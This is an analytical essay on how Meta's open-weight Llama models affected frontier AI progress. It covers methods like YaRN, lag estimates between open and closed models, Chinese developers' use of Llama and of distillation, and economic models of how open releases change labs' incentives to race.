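OpenAI, a frontier lab, adopted at least one method, YaRN, that researchers outside the large labs had developed on Llama. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that they use YaRN to handle up to 131,072 tokens.

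The same models also deal with surplus attention. If *a*ᵢ is the score that a model gives to token *i*, the usual share of attention is e^*a*ᵢ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tokens. OpenAI added a learned number *b*:

share of token *i* = e^*a*ᵢ / (e^*b* + sum of e^*a*ⱼ over all tokens *j*)

When *b* is large, the shares can all be close to zero, so the model no longer needs a token to dump its attention on. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the same device in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. OpenAI calls its version "similar to" earlier work on attention sinks, but that doesn't establish where the idea came from.

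Both examples come from open-weight models, whose design anyone can inspect, so OpenAI had nothing to gain by hiding it. These models were also behind the frontier. Epoch AI scores the larger one at about 141 on its index and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, at 150.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how their best closed models work, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those models uses YaRN, QLoRA or a method derived from them. A lab that borrows an idea has no reason to announce it, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that borrowing is rare. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) asserts that several safety tools first tried on Llama derivatives later reached proprietary frontier models. It names some of the tools but not the models they reached, and it makes this claim while arguing for a law that would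 force labs to release small models.

Release dates suggest that the labs didn't need much help with long inputs. Anthropic released a model that could read 100,000 tokens in May 2023, before the Llama community's methods appeared, and OpenAI followed with 128,000 that November. If OpenAI later switched to YaRN in its closed models as well, it probably saved some training compute, but it already had the capability.

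Ideas also passed from closed models to open ones. OpenAI used similar techniques to teach reasoning to o3, a closed model, and later to its open-weight models. The known contributions from experiments on Llama are small compared with reasoning, but there may be others.

### Can people improve a model they didn't train?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes an earlier step in the argument, that people who obtain a model's weights can build a better model. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he recalls opposing OpenAI's original plan to share its work because he assumed that advanced AI would be a clever algorithm and that anyone who obtained it could become a frontier lab. In practice, building a better model takes enormous amounts of compute. He writes that people who download a model's weights today "can use it but not improve upon it".

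Training even a second-rank model is expensive. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger of its open-weight models, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning costs far less, but its effects are limited. Before the release, OpenAI used its own training system to fine-tune that model, trying to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The model still fell short of the level OpenAI calls "High" in both areas. This supports Alexander, although OpenAI was testing for two particular dangers, not general ability.

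But "not improve upon it" is too strong. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that "every gain comes from post-training", the training done after the base model is built. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could in principle have done the same. But Z.ai attributed the gains to scaling up that training, which takes compute, and it also had the engineers who built the base model. So other companies could probably improve a downloaded model substantially, but hobbyists mostly couldn't.

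A better reply is that the person who discovers a method doesn't have to be the one who builds the better model. Peng and colleagues needed only modest experiments on Llama, and a company with a thousand times their compute could then use the result. This answers Alexander in principle, but only for methods whose benefits show up in small or medium-sized models. Researchers on a university budget could not have found DeepMind's Chinchilla rule or learned how much the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The argument also depends heavily on which methods the labs adopt, which they keep secret.

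### How far open models trail

Supporters of open weights often point out how close open models are to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models by three months on average since January 2023. It put the lag at four months for January to May 2026.

To get these figures, Epoch takes the best open model available on each day and looks for the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results and uses a generous standard, counting the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag in 2026 would be six months.

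The size of the gap in points suggests a similar figure. Open models were 8 points behind in early 2026. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that comes to

8 / 14 × 12 months ≈ 7 months

Even this lag may be an underestimate. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The best open models of 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on eight largely private ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve them imperfectly. Epoch also can't include closed models that the labs have not released, so the true lag may be longer.

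Government testers have found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to be about eight months behind in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The lag was at the longer end on simulated attacks that require many steps. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones.

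In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models lagged by six to seven months in cyber skills, and that GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
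| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why a short lag is not a push on the frontier

A lag of a few months means that open-model developers follow quickly. The lag is measured from the day a closed model reaches a capability, so it can't be used to tell whether open-model developers also speed up the leaders.

Suppose a closed model reaches capability C in January and an open one matches it in May. Suppose also that the closed lab would have reached C in March, and the open developer in July, without methods from the open-model community. The community has then brought the frontier forward by two months, but the lag between the two models is four months either way, so we can't tell from the lag whether the community helped the closed lab.

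Better evidence that wide access speeds research would be an open model that reached an important capability first, or frontier capabilities that began to improve faster after large releases of weights. On average, open models have trailed closed ones throughout the period Epoch AI has measured. The acceleration of 2024 came more than a year after Llama 1, and Epoch links it to reasoning models. These figures could hide a slow effect from Llama, but they provide no evidence of one.

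Developers can also follow quickly without discovering anything that helps the leaders. They know which capabilities are possible, and they can train on the leaders' output, which is called distillation. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six, and called it "somewhat distilled". If he is right about the distillation, the closed labs' models helped shorten the lag.

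## What Chinese developers took from Llama

Chinese developers make today's best open-weight models, and in early 2024 American journalists reported that China's AI companies depended on Llama. If they did, Meta could deserve credit or blame for much of what those companies have built since, depending on what they took from Llama.

Taking a model's weights saves a developer nearly all the cost of training. A developer who takes only the architecture, the layout of the calculation, gets a design that is known to work but still has to train billions of weights from scratch. The training method is separate from both, and covers what text to use, how much of it, and how quickly to adjust the weights. A new model with Llama's architecture can also use the free software that programmers had written for Llama almost immediately.

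### Yi-34B and the New York Times

In November 2023, Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, topped a leaderboard for open models. Its maker, 01.AI, founded eight months earlier by the investor and technologist Kai-Fu Lee, was already worth $1 billion. In February 2024, the New York Times reported that some of Yi's technology came from Llama and that 01.AI had "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data". The article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, presented this as typical of Chinese companies, which it said were "relying almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States".

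Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI had started from Meta's weights. EleutherAI replied that the reporters had misread a discussion on Hugging Face, where a user had asked 01.AI to rename two of Yi's components. The names don't affect what a model can do, but the user wanted Yi to work with programs written for Llama, which find components by name and fail if the names are different.

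EleutherAI agreed that Yi had the same architecture as Llama 2, but pointed out that Meta had not invented any of the parts that distinguish that architecture from the original transformer.

| Part | What it does | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Changes a formula inside each layer, for slightly better results | Google, 2020 |
| Rotary positions | Records the order of tokens by turning pairs of numbers | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
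| Pre-norm | Rescales the numbers before each step, which makes training more reliable | Several groups, one of them partly Chinese |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares stored numbers between parts of the model to save memory | Google, 2023 |

Meta had disclosed almost nothing about Llama 2's training text and had not released the training code. 01.AI therefore had to collect its own English and Chinese text and build its own training system.

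Two weeks after the New York Times article, 01.AI published a technical report, *Yi* (2024), stating that it had trained the model from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations (6 × 34 billion parameters × 3.1 trillion tokens), slightly more than Meta used for the largest Llama 1. Using Llama's architecture did not reduce that compute, though starting from Llama's weights would have avoided most of it.

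Still, EleutherAI's rebuttal goes a little too far. It argued that Yi was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on models that nobody outside Google could download, but 01.AI acknowledged in *Yi* that its code was based on Meta's implementation. EleutherAI also claimed more broadly that releasing Llama 2's weights did not make it any easier for other teams to build a competitor. That may be true of a company with 01.AI's money, but it isn't true of people who could not afford to train a base model.

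### Developers who started from the weights

In April 2023, weeks after Llama leaked, Yiming Cui, Ziqing Yang and Xin Yao began publishing Chinese versions of it. In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023), they explain that the original model understood some Chinese but wrote it poorly. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens included fewer than 1,000 Chinese characters, so the model split each of the others into three or four tokens.

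"Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca" describes how a team adapted Meta's Llama weights to Chinese. The team enlarged the vocabulary to 49,953 tokens, which cut one sample sentence from 35 tokens to 16. Llama had no weights for the new tokens, so the team trained some, along with small LoRA additions to the rest of the model, on 20 to 120 GB of mostly Chinese text. This took at most 48 chips, while Meta had used 2,048 to develop the original models. The team then made the result into an assistant by fine-tuning it on millions of examples, some of which they had generated with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

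The most notorious Chinese use of Llama's weights is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, that six researchers had described it in a paper that June. Some worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues, and hoped to use it later for planning and command decisions. Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce its rules once the weights were public.

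Reuters called the base model Llama 2 but gave the release date of the first Llama. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B, which suggests it was the first version. If so, the researchers may have used a leaked copy.

ChatBIT shows that Meta could not control who used its models, but it's a poor example of acceleration. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what it could do, and its makers did not explain how they measured its performance. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records used to fine-tune it "a drop in the ocean". She had an interest in playing it down, but she was right that so little data could teach the model only a narrow skill. The researchers also had alternatives. By the time their paper appeared, Alibaba had spent nine months giving away a model of similar size that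 was much better at Chinese.

Ordinary companies used Llama much more than the army did. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024) reports that most Chinese firms looking for business opportunities in generative AI relied on OpenAI's paid service, Google's Gemini or open models such as Llama 2 and 3, rather than training large models from scratch. In May 2024 a Chinese standards body dropped a draft rule that could have effectively banned foreign models. Triolo and Schaefer took this as a sign that regulators worried more about holding back innovation than about the security of foreign models.

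That is good evidence that Llama helped AI spread in China. But the same article reported that about 50 Chinese companies were developing their own models, and the companies that matter most to the frontier are among them.

### How Alibaba and DeepSeek designed their models

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, acknowledged in *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) that it had adopted Llama's approach to training and modified its architecture for the first Qwen models. It added extra weights to the attention calculation, for example, and kept certain numbers at higher precision. Alibaba trained the models itself, on up to 3 trillion tokens of its own text. It built their vocabulary by adding Chinese characters and words to one that OpenAI had published.

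Chinese developers also borrowed from Llama's users. To let Qwen process longer texts, Bai and colleagues used methods that Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle had developed on Llama months earlier. This is a clear case of work on Llama's weights helping another company's base model, though Qwen was well behind GPT-4 at the time.

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, also trained its own models. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of programming models trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. The models use rotary position embeddings, and the largest also uses grouped-query attention, as the largest Llama 2 model does. But Meta invented neither technique, so the resemblance doesn't show that DeepSeek copied Llama.

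Llama's training method may have been more valuable to copy than its architecture. Meta had trained its small models on far more text than DeepMind's rule recommends, and the Chinese developers exceeded the recommendation by even more than Meta had with the first Llama.

| Model | Tokens per weight | Llama 1 of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 343 | 149 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 214 | 77 |
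| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | 61 | 43 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 91 | 43 |

Like Meta, 01.AI wanted a model that was cheap to run. It chose 34 billion weights so that the compressed model would fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and it used extra training text to make up for the smaller size. It also cited other research for this approach, and anyone paying to run a model could have worked it out. But Meta had tested it at great expense and published the results, so later developers could follow with much less risk.

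Llama was bad at Chinese, which gave these companies a good reason not to use Meta's weights. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the largest Llama 2 scored 50.1 per cent. Bai and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with only 1.8 billion weights scored 54.7, and that small models from three other Chinese developers also beat Llama 2. Scores like these can overstate the ability of a model whose training included similar questions, and Alibaba had mixed instruction examples into Qwen's base training. Even so, by September 2023 a Chinese company that wanted a base model for Chinese users could get a better one than Llama from a Chinese developer.

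By 2024 DeepSeek was developing its own architecture. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why in a July interview that appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer said that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture and concentrated on applications. Liang thought this reasonable for companies that wanted to launch products quickly. "But our destination is AGI," he said, and for that DeepSeek needed designs that got more out of limited resources. He estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the best in the world in training efficiency and running costs.

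Liang had an obvious interest in presenting his company as original, but its published work supports him. While a model generates text, it stores some numbers for every earlier token. DeepSeek-V2, released that May, compressed these numbers into 5 to 13 per cent of the usual memory. It also used only part of its network for each token. According to ChinaTalk, it cost about a seventh as much to run as the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. DeepSeek was able to experiment because High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 A100 chips, roughly five times as many as Meta had used to develop the first Llama. Liang said money had never been the problem, but restrictions on shipments of advanced chips were.

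### How Qwen overtook Llama

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama or its architecture, but that the country's best models did not depend on American-trained ones for long. As examples of building on Llama, they link to the project by Cui and colleagues, which used Meta's weights, and to an article about Yi, which used only the architecture.

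By 2025 people outside China were building on Chinese models instead. That September, Qwen passed Llama to become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and 63 per cent of new fine-tunes and other derivatives on the site came from Chinese base models.

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. The four-to-one ratio between Qwen and Llama is uncertain, because Meta had already counted more than 85,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face in December 2024. The two counts must use different definitions. Hugging Face's count for Qwen also rises to more than 200,000 if it includes every model that carries the Qwen label. But the trend is clear, since downloads and new derivatives both moved in the same direction.

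In 2024 Triolo and Schaefer thought Chinese firms could probably stay competitive only by using open-source tools, so they called it a critical question whether Meta and others would keep releasing better open models. After Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta released no open model for 16 months, but Chinese developers did not fall back. In December 2025, 22 Chinese releases from five labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, though Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game this ranking. Some of these developers may have learned a lot from Llama in 2023, but by 2025 they were doing well without a new Llama model.

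Chinese developers also learned from one another. According to Hugging Face, Tencent put DeepSeek's model into its consumer products before releasing more models of its own, and companies known for their apps, such as Xiaomi and the food-delivery firm Meituan, began training models once cheap, capable open ones were available. Earlier, these companies might have started from Llama.

### Answers from American closed models

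Chinese developers could also draw on American work without Meta, by distilling the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

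Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). It found that the practice of using US models to train Chinese ones had spread from universities to industry, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data. In late 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a second OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

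A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. A team pays for the answer to a hard question once and can then train any number of models on it. This matters most to developers who are short of chips.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Each side has a reason to prefer its own account, since the US government wants to restrict distillation and people close to the companies would rather credit their engineers.

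The documents don't settle the matter either. They are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but most of the examples in AsiaOne concern small models or narrow skills. Some also relied on older teacher models. For example, a February 2026 paper by researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong used GPT-4o, which was then almost two years old. A company that was secretly training its best model on the latest American ones would be very unlikely to disclose this in a patent or a job advertisement, so the lack of such examples is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

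"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that a better base model helps far more than imitation data, which suggests a limit to what developers can gain from distillation, or training on another model's answers. Distillation has improved since then, partly because developers can now train on whole worked solutions. But it still requires a good base model, so Chinese companies had to train strong ones before American models' answers could help them much.

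### What DeepSeek-R1 owed to each

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, in January 2025. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes it as matching OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek's free assistant, which ran on its new models, set off a global selloff in technology shares. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Investors were reacting mainly to the idea that a Chinese company could build such a model cheaply, since OpenAI had shown four months earlier that the capability was possible.

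DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, not on Llama's weights. V3 has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. By then, copying Llama's architecture would have made DeepSeek's work more expensive.

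DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it taught the base model to reason. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward *r*, mostly by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code it contained. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others:

score = (*r* − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If four of the 16 answers are right, and right answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An early version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason by this method alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition.

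This process doesn't need a stronger model to supply the reasoning, so distillation can't fully explain R1. But DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of base training. Outsiders can't check this, because DeepSeek has not published the data.

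DeepSeek used Llama's weights for some of the six smaller models it released with R1, which range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made all six by fine-tuning existing models on R1's answers. The Llama-based models learned from R1, so the main benefit went to people who already used Llama. Without Meta's models, DeepSeek could have used other open models, such as Qwen.

For Chinese researchers and businesses that lacked the resources to train a base model, Llama's weights probably mattered more than distillation until good Chinese models replaced them. The leading developers mostly used Llama as a tested design and training method, which saved them some experiments in 2023. American closed models remained useful to them for longer, both as a source of answers to train on and as proof of what was possible. R1 probably owed more to OpenAI than to Meta because o1 had provided that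 proof, and DeepSeek matched o1 within months even though OpenAI had kept o1's weights private.

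## Effects on investment and competition

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and kept the model's weights private, but the product still drew money and rivals into the field. A free model like Llama might do the same, but it also takes away some of the revenue that makes racing worthwhile, so it could increase or reduce competition.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS used data from Similarweb, which infers traffic partly from browser extensions. Two people who knew the actual figures told the New York Times that ChatGPT had just over 30 million users after two months, and Willison (2023) thought this number more reliable. Even the lower figure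 was enough to alarm Google, whatever RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red". According to a January 2023 New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald, he then called in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, to review the company's AI strategy. A panel of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to review its AI projects. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot. Its internal slides listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot. Google set a lower bar for other products, aiming to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

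Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, but had offered it to only a few people. So ChatGPT changed Google's willingness to release such a product more than its ability to build one. According to the New York Times report that Willison summarised, OpenAI had itself released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, and was surprised by its success.

### Spending on data centres

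Capital expenditure is what companies spend on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Four American companies spend far more on such assets for AI than anyone else. The growth rates below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the 2026 plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% | $170 billion |
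| Google | Roughly flat | +63% | +74% | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | Fell | +40% | +84% | $135–145 billion |
| Amazon's cloud business | Fell | Doubled | +81% | $220 billion (all of Amazon) |
| Four companies together | – | $251 billion | $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

Only Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, increased its spending sharply in the first year. Its total rose from about $28 billion to $41 billion, as calculated from the growth rates. Google took more than a year to start building much faster.

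These totals understate the early response because a company can buy AI chips instead of other equipment without spending more overall. Meta was shifting spending towards AI even as it cut its overall budget. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

It's hard to say how much of the 2023 surge was due to ChatGPT, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only 15 weeks later. Quarterly accounts can't separate the response to a popular product from the response to a much better model. The distinction hardly matters for a comparison with Meta, since OpenAI made both. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* measures from GPT-4's release and finds that spending by the same four companies and Oracle has grown by 70 per cent a year.

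By 2025 the companies had much more evidence to go on than a chatbot launch, and they kept adjusting their plans. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its building, abandoned leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that growth would slow, but it reversed that guidance a quarter later. During 2026 the four companies raised their combined plans for the year from about $640 billion to at least $720 billion, and they are unlikely to have done so because of a chatbot launch in 2022. Customers were also asking for more than the data centres could supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only three- to fourfold.

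The launch therefore probably explains much of the boom's timing, but not its size. The companies plan to spend about $480 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2024, and they could have cancelled most of that if later models had disappointed.

Profits don't yet explain the spending either. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that investors are still watching for returns, and that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70 per cent in a year. Part of the motive is fear of rivals. According to Silicon Canals, Pichai has argued that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If every company thinks this way, each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend more.

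Much of this money does little to advance frontier AI. The research firm CreditSights expected about three-quarters of the 2026 total to be spent on AI, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But the frontier developers' budgets have grown even faster than the total. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

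### Taylor's model of free competition

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (2024) that better open models should weaken the incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

Let f(*x*) be what a model that cost *x* to train is worth to one customer for one day. The best open model cost *x* and is free. A company that spends *y* on a better closed model can't charge the full f(*y*), because customers can always use the free one. They will pay only for the improvement. With *n* identical customers over *m* days,

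revenue = *nm* × (f(*y*) − f(*x*))

Suppose that f is the square root, so that each extra unit of spending adds less value than the one before, and that the market factor *nm* is 10. Then

profit = 10(√*y* − √*x*) − *y*

Raising *y* by one unit adds about 5/√*y* in revenue and costs one unit, so the company should keep spending until the two are equal, at *y* = 25. The open model doesn't affect this figure, because *x* only subtracts a fixed amount from revenue. With *y* = 25, profit is 25 − 10√*x*.

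| Cost of the best open model, *x* | Best spending on the closed model | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 6.25 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 (spending 25 would lose 5) | 0 |

Each improvement in the free model reduces the company's profit but does not change its spending until *x* reaches 6.25. Above that, the company leaves the market. At 6.25, the free model has cost a quarter as much to train as the company's model and gives customers half as much value.

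Taylor also considered a company that already has a closed model and expects a free one to overtake it. Suppose the company's current model cost 9 and it could upgrade to one that cost 36, while the free model cost 1. If the free model never improves, the upgrade adds 10 × (6 − 3) = 30 in revenue. Suppose instead that a free model that cost 16 will be released halfway through the period. Without the upgrade, the company earns 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 in the first half and nothing in the second. With it, the company earns 5 × (6 − 1) + 5 × (6 − 4) = 35, so the upgrade adds only 25. If the upgrade costs 27, the company would have gained 3 from it had the free model not improved, but now expects to lose 2 and won't upgrade.

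Taylor assumed a single closed developer and acknowledged that this is unrealistic. Two companies with identical models would undercut each other until neither earned anything, which would discourage training even more. She thought real models differ enough in their strengths that each has something like a small monopoly.

### Reasons to race anyway

Taylor's model doesn't support the usual objection that a company will hurry to stay ahead of a free rival. In the upgrade example, the company loses 15 in sales if it launches its new AI model halfway through the period instead of at the start, whether or not a better free one is coming. In practice, though, customers who have rebuilt their software around a free model may not come back, so falling behind even briefly could cost a company years of sales. AI company founders also tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed, and may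 respond to a shrinking market by spending more.

The objection is strongest for a developer that would rather not advance the frontier. Suppose a safety-minded lab spends only enough to keep its model worth paying for, which means making it worth 2 more than the free one. When the free model costs 1 to build, the lab has to spend 9, since √9 − √1 = 2. When the free model costs 4, the lab has to spend 16, almost twice as much, whereas a company that maximised profit would have spent 25 in both cases. The cautious lab eventually gives up too, at about *x* = 6.1, when its profit disappears. So Llama could have sped up safety-motivated labs if they really do hold back, but not if they were already spending as much as was profitable.

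Open models also make closed ones easier to build, because engineers gain experience from them and developers learn which methods work. If this lets a company train any given model for 20 per cent less, its best spending in the square-root example rises from 25 to about 31, which buys a model that would previously have cost 39. The company can also stay in the market until the free model is one that cost 9.8 to train. On the other hand, open models let some people who might have joined a frontier lab do interesting work elsewhere.

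Taylor also left out the cost of running models, which she thought was usually small compared with revenue. That is a poor assumption for 2026, when computing capacity is scarce. Anyone who downloads a free model still has to buy or rent chips to run it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent them out. A good free model could therefore reduce a closed developer's profits while increasing spending on data centres.

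The model fits governments worst, because a government may want a lead over other countries for military or political reasons even if customers would pay little for it. A government that thinks it is too far behind to compete may put its money elsewhere, but an open model that brings its researchers close to the frontier could lead it to invest in AI instead. This argument probably applies best to countries without strong developers of their own, since China's leading companies trained their own base models.

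### Who gains from opening a model

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) uses a game to study when a developer would choose to open its model. Each team's position is the sum of its own progress, what it gains from outside contributors if it opens its model, and what it learns from models other teams open. Each team tries to maximise its lead over its best rival, or to minimise the gap if it is behind.

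Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that teams far behind have the most to gain from opening their models, since those models are of little use to the leaders. As an illustration, a leader starts at 10 and a follower at 6. If the follower opens its model, volunteers improve it by 1 and the leader learns enough to gain 0.5. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3.5, so the follower benefits from opening. If the leader opens its model instead, it also gains 1, but the follower gains 3. The gap shrinks to 2, so the leader does better by staying closed.

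Meta's record mostly fits. It gave its models away while it trailed OpenAI and Google, and it kept Muse Spark private at first. Its later decision to release a version of Muse Spark fits less well.

The follower's release also raises the leader from 10 to 10.5, so in this example it speeds up the frontier a little. But that depends on how much a leader learns from a weaker model, which Mladenovic and colleagues don't estimate. They also treat the progress each team makes on its own as fixed, so their game can explain why Meta might release Llama but can't be used to predict whether rivals would respond by spending more or less.

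### The Google memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company arguing that Google had no "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it a month later under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) reported that Sernau wrote it.

In an internal memo in 2023, Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote, "We aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI". He thought the open-source community would win. It had got hold of Llama a month earlier and, he wrote, was doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected people to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good. He thought giant models were slowing Google down, and urged it to learn from outside developers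 and publish the weights of some small models. He also called Meta "the one clear winner", because volunteers were improving its architecture for free and Meta could put their work straight into its products.

If Google had followed this advice, Llama would have slowed the race in much the way Taylor describes, by convincing a leading company that big models were no longer a good investment. But Sernau relied partly on comparisons like Vicuna's, which Gudibande and colleagues soon showed were misleading. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with him. According to *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*, so did Demis Hassabis, who told The Verge that July that he believed the memo was real but hadn't read it in detail.

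Google later released Gemma, a family of small open models, but it kept building large models too. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is about six times what it spent in 2023.

The memo is better evidence that people inside frontier labs were watching the work on Llama. Sernau complained that Google was neglecting LoRA, which Llama's users relied on for cheap fine-tuning. But LoRA was older than Llama, so Google didn't need Llama to find out about it. Llama's users had mainly shown how useful LoRA was.

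### Falling prices and a growing market

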